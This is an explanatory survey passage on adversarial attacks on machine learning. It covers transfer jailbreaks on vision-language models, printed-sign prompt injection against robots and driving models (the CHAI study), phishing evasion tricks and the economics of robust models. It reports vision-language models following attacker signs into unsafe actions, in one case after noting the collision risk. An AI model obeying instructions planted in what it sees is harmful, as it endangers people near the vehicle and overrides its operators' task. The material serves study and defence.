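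Later attacks on commercial chatbots, such as the one by Jia and colleagues, did transfer. They differed from the 2024 experiments in several ways:

| | Image jailbreaks of 2024 | Later transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful answers to many requests | A description that matches another picture |
| What the attacker optimises | The language model's written answer | The vision encoder's output |
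| Reuse | One image for many requests | A new perturbation for each pair of images |
| Surrogates | Complete vision-language models | Public vision encoders |

The change of goal is probably the most important difference. Vision encoders learn from similar photographs and captions, so if one encoder represents an image as a cat, others often will too. The language model then describes what it receives, so the attack does not have to defeat any safety training. A jailbreak image has to produce an unusual signal that switches off refusals, and each connecting network may pass that signal on differently. This would also explain why sharing an encoder was not enough for jailbreak images to transfer in 2024. The explanation remains a conjecture because no experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time.

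The later results therefore don't refute the earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also said they were not claiming that transferable attacks were impossible, and that a better search might find them. Their contrast between images and text now looks weaker, because they compared image attacks that failed to transfer with the 2023 text suffixes, whose transfer turned out to be unreliable.

### Models that obey printed signs

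If a model reads text in images, an attacker can use a simpler method and write an instruction on a sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested this attack in *CHAI* (2025) on robots and vehicles that use a vision-language model to decide what to do. The models were GPT-4o and InternVL, an open model that can run on the vehicle's own computer.

The threat model was a black-box attacker who knows the vehicle's task and standing instructions and can query its model beforehand. A second language model proposed wordings for the sign, and an automatic search chose the wording and colours together. The same sign had to work on several images of a scene, so the attack was universal in a limited sense.

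Three tasks used simulated scenes or driving photographs: a drone choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, a driving system choosing an action such as braking for pedestrians, and a drone finding a particular police car. The study's headline attack success rates are up to 95.5% for car tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drone landing. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) repeats these figures. The detailed results in the revised study differ slightly, with 92.0% to 92.5% for tracking and 72.8% for landing.

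The study also tested the signs on images not used in the search. The table gives the share of images on which the model chose the attacker's answer, with and without the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking a car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

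InternVL often chose the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points in the driving task. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake without a sign, but it was easier to mislead with one, which Burbano and colleagues think is because it reads text better.

As in earlier universal attacks, designing one sign to work on many images made it less effective on the original images but more effective on new ones. For drone landing with GPT-4o, signs designed for a single image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image, compared with 72.8% for reusable signs. On new images, the single-image signs succeeded 48.4% of the time and the reusable signs about 71%.

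Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs against a small robot car in a university building. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o output a command to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with a sign beside it. InternVL's rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The tests varied the lighting and the robot's position, but conditions in a corridor vary far less than on a street.

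Printing hardly weakened these attacks, whereas it removed most of the effect of some computed patches. Letters are designed to be legible from a distance and at an angle, so the attacker does not have to preserve a delicate pattern. The model reads the sign correctly but wrongly follows it, so a defence that only improves the model's perception would not correct the mistake. In one case GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but still told it to proceed because of the sign.

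For the same reason, the signs fit the usual definition of an adversarial example only loosely. Both people and the model read the signs correctly, but people would see that they had no authority. The signs do not look natural either, because a passer-by can read what they tell the vehicle to do. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, and some passers-by would be unable to read those.

Burbano and colleagues argue that simple defences would work only in restricted settings. A household robot could accept instructions only from family members, but a car on a public road may need to follow a sign held by a stranger at roadworks. The car would have to check whether an instruction makes sense in its situation.

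The study's driving results come from photographs and a research system called DriveLM, and its only physical vehicles were small robots, so it did not test any car on sale. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, therefore describes the attack as not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. The attacker would also need to know which model a car uses and that model's instructions, and the car would have to let the model's answer override its other safety systems.

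## Whether research has moved closer to what real attackers do

An attacker who misleads a robot with a printed instruction needs neither gradients nor the model's weights. Surveys often describe the whole field as moving towards practical attacks like this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, write that attacks have evolved from white-box to black-box settings, and from a focus on success alone to a balance between success, stealth, robustness and efficiency. To conclude that research now resembles real attacks, four claims have to be true:

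1. Researchers have moved from small pixel changes to physical, natural-looking, universal and transferable attacks.
2. The newer attacks require less knowledge of the model and less access to it.
3. The newer attacks work outside the laboratory.
4. Real attackers would choose them over simpler methods.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, an attack might work on a product without access to its model, but criminals would ignore it if a simpler trick did the same job.

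### When each kind of attack appeared

The dates of the first papers do not show one kind of attack replacing another.

| Date | Work | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingerprints from plastic-like material | Physical objects that fool a recognition system |
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues changed a few words in spam emails | Altered inputs that pass a filter and stay readable |
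| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack | Iterative attacks on deep networks, and transfer between them |
| 2014 | FGSM | Single-step attacks |
| 2016 | Printed photographs and eyeglass frames | Physical attacks on deep networks |
| 2016 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' perturbations | Universal attacks on images |
| 2017 | Stickers that look like graffiti on stop signs | Natural-looking changes to objects |
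| 2019 | Wallace and colleagues' trigger words | Universal attacks on text |

Iterative attacks came before single-step ones, and physical, universal and natural-looking attacks on deep networks all appeared within four years of the L-BFGS attack. Researchers therefore never spent long studying only single-step noise.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports the two earliest cases in the table and calls it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the year many papers give for Szegedy's discovery. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) corrects the same mistake nine years later. The date matters because the early research was about spam, where attackers were already active.

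In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside images, where text filters could not read them. Filter designers responded by storing fingerprints of known spam images and extracting the text with character-recognition software. Spammers then added random noise to their images, making them look like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Real attackers were adding noise to images to defeat software several years before researchers did it to deep networks. They computed no gradients and did not need to hide the noise, since the recipient only had to be able to read the message.

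Gilmer and colleagues exempt research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism of the field, and note that most research on defences against small perturbations developed without close links to that older work. Researchers moved away from what real attackers do when they turned from spam filters to invisible pixel changes, so the later interest in physical objects and black-box access partly reverses that move.

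Older methods also remain in use. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gradient attacks with an L∞ budget on medical images, including FGSM, its iterative version and PGD. Many physical, universal and transfer attacks rely on the same gradient steps.

### What researchers publish

The date of a first paper does not show how much research followed it, but Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) provide some counts in *FRAME*. They built a tool that estimates the risk of attacks on a given machine-learning system, and collected success rates for it from papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences.

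White-box attacks make up 52% of the records overall and about 55% in computer vision and speech, but black-box attacks make up about 55% in language processing and cybersecurity. Vision accounts for 56% of the papers, and the number of vision papers rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. Digital attacks had higher success rates than physical ones in every field that had both.

These figures only weakly support the idea of a shift. Shapira and colleagues report one white-box share for the whole period, which doesn't show whether the share has fallen. They don't separate single-step, iterative, universal and natural-looking attacks, and their records also include other threats, such as tampering with training data. A paper that tests an attack in both white-box and black-box settings produces two records, one of each kind, which moves the split closer to one half.

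The language model GPT-4o extracted the records from the papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. If a fifth of the white-box and black-box labels were wrong at random, the true white-box share would be about 53%, so random mistakes hardly matter. A consistent mistake, such as labelling transfer attacks as white-box because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, could matter much more.

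*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a smaller review done by hand, gives a similar picture. It covers all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% evaluated on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs. The share of realistic tests is probably lower at machine-learning conferences, since one would expect the most realistic attackers at security conferences.

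Apruzzese and colleagues saw an increase in attack papers that limit what the attacker knows or how many queries it can send. This supports the idea of a shift, although they give no yearly figures.

### What attackers need to know and reach

Each of the newer kinds of attack removes one requirement and leaves others in place.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker no longer needs | What the attacker still needs |
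|---|---|---|
| Transferable | The attacked model's weights or outputs | A surrogate that resembles the attacked model |
| Universal | The particular input in advance | A way to add the change to each input |
| Physical | Access to the image file | Access to the object or place, and usually the weights of some model |
| Natural-looking | An input that nobody inspects | A choice of ordinary-looking changes wide enough to include one that works |

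Many of the well-known physical experiments, including those with the eyeglass frames and the 3D-printed turtle, assumed full white-box access. A physical attack can therefore account for realistic camera conditions while still assuming that the attacker knows an unrealistic amount about the model.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues report a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. They asked what a third party could access in one of the respondent's projects. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for attacks that do not require the model itself. A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs.

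They also asked how many queries an outsider could send and compared the answers with what published black-box attacks need.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

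Few systems set their query limit near the number of queries that most published attacks need. An attack that needs 1,000 queries is possible on about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 is possible on about 29%. Researchers would count this tenfold reduction as a large improvement, but it makes few additional systems vulnerable. An attack that needs only a handful of queries, or none, would be possible on more systems.

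The survey probably understates what attackers can reach, because it covers the access that companies knowingly give and misses theft, leaks and careless design. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all. Anyone who installs such an app may be able to extract the weights.

Almost half (48.1%) of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey said that they take a model from a third party and train it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker who guesses which one has a very close surrogate. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images transferred only between models this closely related. The survey's sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the answers describe what respondents believed about their own systems.

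Even an attacker with no access to a model has to know something about the system around it. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that runs a program and monitors its behaviour. An attacker who adds code that never runs does not change that behaviour. Apruzzese and colleagues add that papers often call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the model but not how the system processes inputs before they reach it.

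### Success outside the laboratory

Published success rates were a poor guide to what happened on cars, where three physical attacks hid a sign in only 2 of 30 combinations. The rest of a product can get in the way as well as its model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, describe how Facebook filtered spam in four layers:

- **Automation.** The system checks whether a script or bot is acting, which also stops attackers who send many test queries in a short time.
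- **Access.** It looks for fake or stolen accounts.
- **Activity.** It looks for unusual behaviour, such as an account that posts much faster than people normally do.
- **Application.** Classifiers inspect the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

Most research on adversarial examples attacks only the kind of classifier used in the application layer. If a perturbed image fools that classifier 90% of the time, each of the other three layers lets through 30% of attempts, and the layers act independently, only about 2.4% of attempts succeed. It is also hard for spammers to learn from failure, because they usually cannot tell which layer blocked them and the system may not always react the same way to the same post.

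However, more components do not always make a system safe. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could not see inside the detectors, but they received a phishing probability for every page they submitted. Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages.

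Counting queries, the usual measure of an attack's efficiency, leaves out the attacker's working time, which can be the larger part of the effort. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed contestant used 608, but the winners were two people who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of web pages instead of automated search. Real phishers would also find the task harder than the contestants did, since they rarely see a detector's score.

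Some attacks succeed on real products without causing the model to make a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues describe work by Nassi and colleagues, who made real cars stop by showing them "phantom" human figures with no depth. The detector correctly identified a human shape, and the car braked because it was designed to be cautious. This attack is closer to a practical threat than many printed patches, but it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

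*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examines an attack on voice recognition that combines several properties of newer attacks. The attacker plays one universal sound while speaking, and the system accepts the attacker as someone else. The attack appears to need a room of known size and contents, with the microphone at a set distance. A bank could defeat it by accepting calls only from a customer's registered phone.

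### What attackers do instead

The strongest direct evidence about real attackers comes from phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so a person had to check them. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then looked for the cause of each uncertain result.

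| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

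Some pages combined several tricks, so the numbers add up to more than 100. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably didn't use gradient computations to make any of these changes. Phishers have used many of these tricks for decades to confuse character-recognition software, and the tricks still work.

However, the sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that a fake page was genuine, so the page would never reach a human checker. The researchers also concede that nobody can prove how a page was made without asking the person who made it. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common but does not rule out computed ones.

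Records of incidents are also sparse. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Victims may not notice or report such attacks, so the counts are a minimum. They also predate the wide use of chatbots and AI agents, so they do not show how often criminals now use jailbreaks or prompt injection.

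Raff and colleagues reviewed eight widely cited "real-world" cases, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In several of them, researchers, not criminals, had carried out the attack. The clearest case of crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check, submitted invoices under other people's names, and took $77 million. They did not need a perturbation because they could convincingly imitate the right face. In another case, researchers got malicious files past an antivirus product by adding text from its list of trusted software.

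Attackers often have an easier route to the same result than adversarial perturbation. Someone with enough access to a hospital's systems to perturb a patient's scan could more easily change the diagnosis by editing the medical record. Malware authors can hide a program's contents with widely available "packing" tools. Gilmer and colleagues treat an easier route as a sign that a study has overlooked something important about the system's security.

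One plausible attacker is someone who illegally streams a boxing match while an automated system looks for copies. The attacker may crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen, as pirates already do. Viewers will put up with these changes as long as they can follow the fight, so the attacker has no reason to keep them small.

By contrast, Gilmer and colleagues struggled to find a convincing case for an attack that must avoid suspicion. They considered a voicemail that secretly orders a home assistant to unlock a door. The disguise matters only if someone is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud, since a spoken confirmation would reveal the attack anyway.

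This may change, because attackers can reuse perturbations that others have computed instead of computing gradients themselves. Anyone can already download universal perturbations or buy clothing with computed patterns. But a fixed pattern makes an attack easy to recognise, so defenders can collect examples and train on them, much as filter designers stored fingerprints of known spam images. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, said in 2022 that the expensive part is the engineering needed to produce varied attacks with no recognisable signature.

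Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to become more attractive for a different reason. They think that as companies fix their ordinary security weaknesses, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way to attack them.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues use this evidence to argue that most companies don't need robust models at present. They compare the errors of an ordinary model with those of a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer errors only if

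$$z< A\,p$$

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. For it to improve overall accuracy, attacks would have to make up more than 8.3% of all inputs, even if the robust model were as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was only 45.8%, which raises the required share to about 15%.

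The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same robust model is worthwhile once about 0.17% of inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much. For example, a borrower whom a bank approves by mistake may still repay the loan, while a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad.

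They also count the cost of training, which they put at 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. This looks too high for adversarial training alone, since a seven-step attack makes training about seven times slower. They based their estimates of how likely each type of attack is on judgement, not measurements.

They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. Robustness also matters when attackers have the model itself, either because it comes with a product, such as antivirus software on a home computer, or because it has already been stolen. In other cases they prefer measures such as requiring customers to register, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its decisions.

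### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers who study white-box attacks can reply that they were never trying to imitate a typical criminal. Biggio and Roli describe white-box tests as a way to find out how far a model's performance can fall. They contrast reactive designers, who respond after an attack, as the makers of spam filters did, with proactive designers, who simulate attacks before releasing a system. Because proactive designers cannot know what future attackers will learn, they can reasonably assume that attackers will know everything.

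Such tests can change which model a designer picks. Suppose one classifier has 95% accuracy on clean images and another has 92%, but under a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255, the first falls to 20% and the second to 60%. The designer might then choose the second, even if no attacker has yet appeared. But a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, as the broken defences of 2018 showed.

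The critics accept much of this. Apruzzese and colleagues say it is appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge, but that companies can reasonably deal with common threats first. Raff and colleagues defend attack research as a way to learn what models have learned and why. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the small-perturbation problem a "toy game" and compares it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is simple and convenient. The game is useful because its rules are clear and defenders still find it extremely hard to win. The paper also asks for practical benchmarks of more realistic situations.

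White-box research is worthwhile as a way to measure the worst case, whether or not the field has moved closer to real attackers. Its value for that purpose therefore doesn't support the claim that the field has made this move.

The reply also covers only the attacker's knowledge, which is half of the threat model. A white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255 knows everything about the model but can change each pixel only slightly, while the boxing pirate knows almost nothing about the copyright detector but can change the picture in any way that viewers will accept. A detector that recognises every copy within the budget can still miss one that the pirate has cropped, so passing the white-box test does not guarantee safety against an attacker who knows far less. To measure the worst case for that detector, researchers would have to let the attacker crop, stretch and re-film the video as well.
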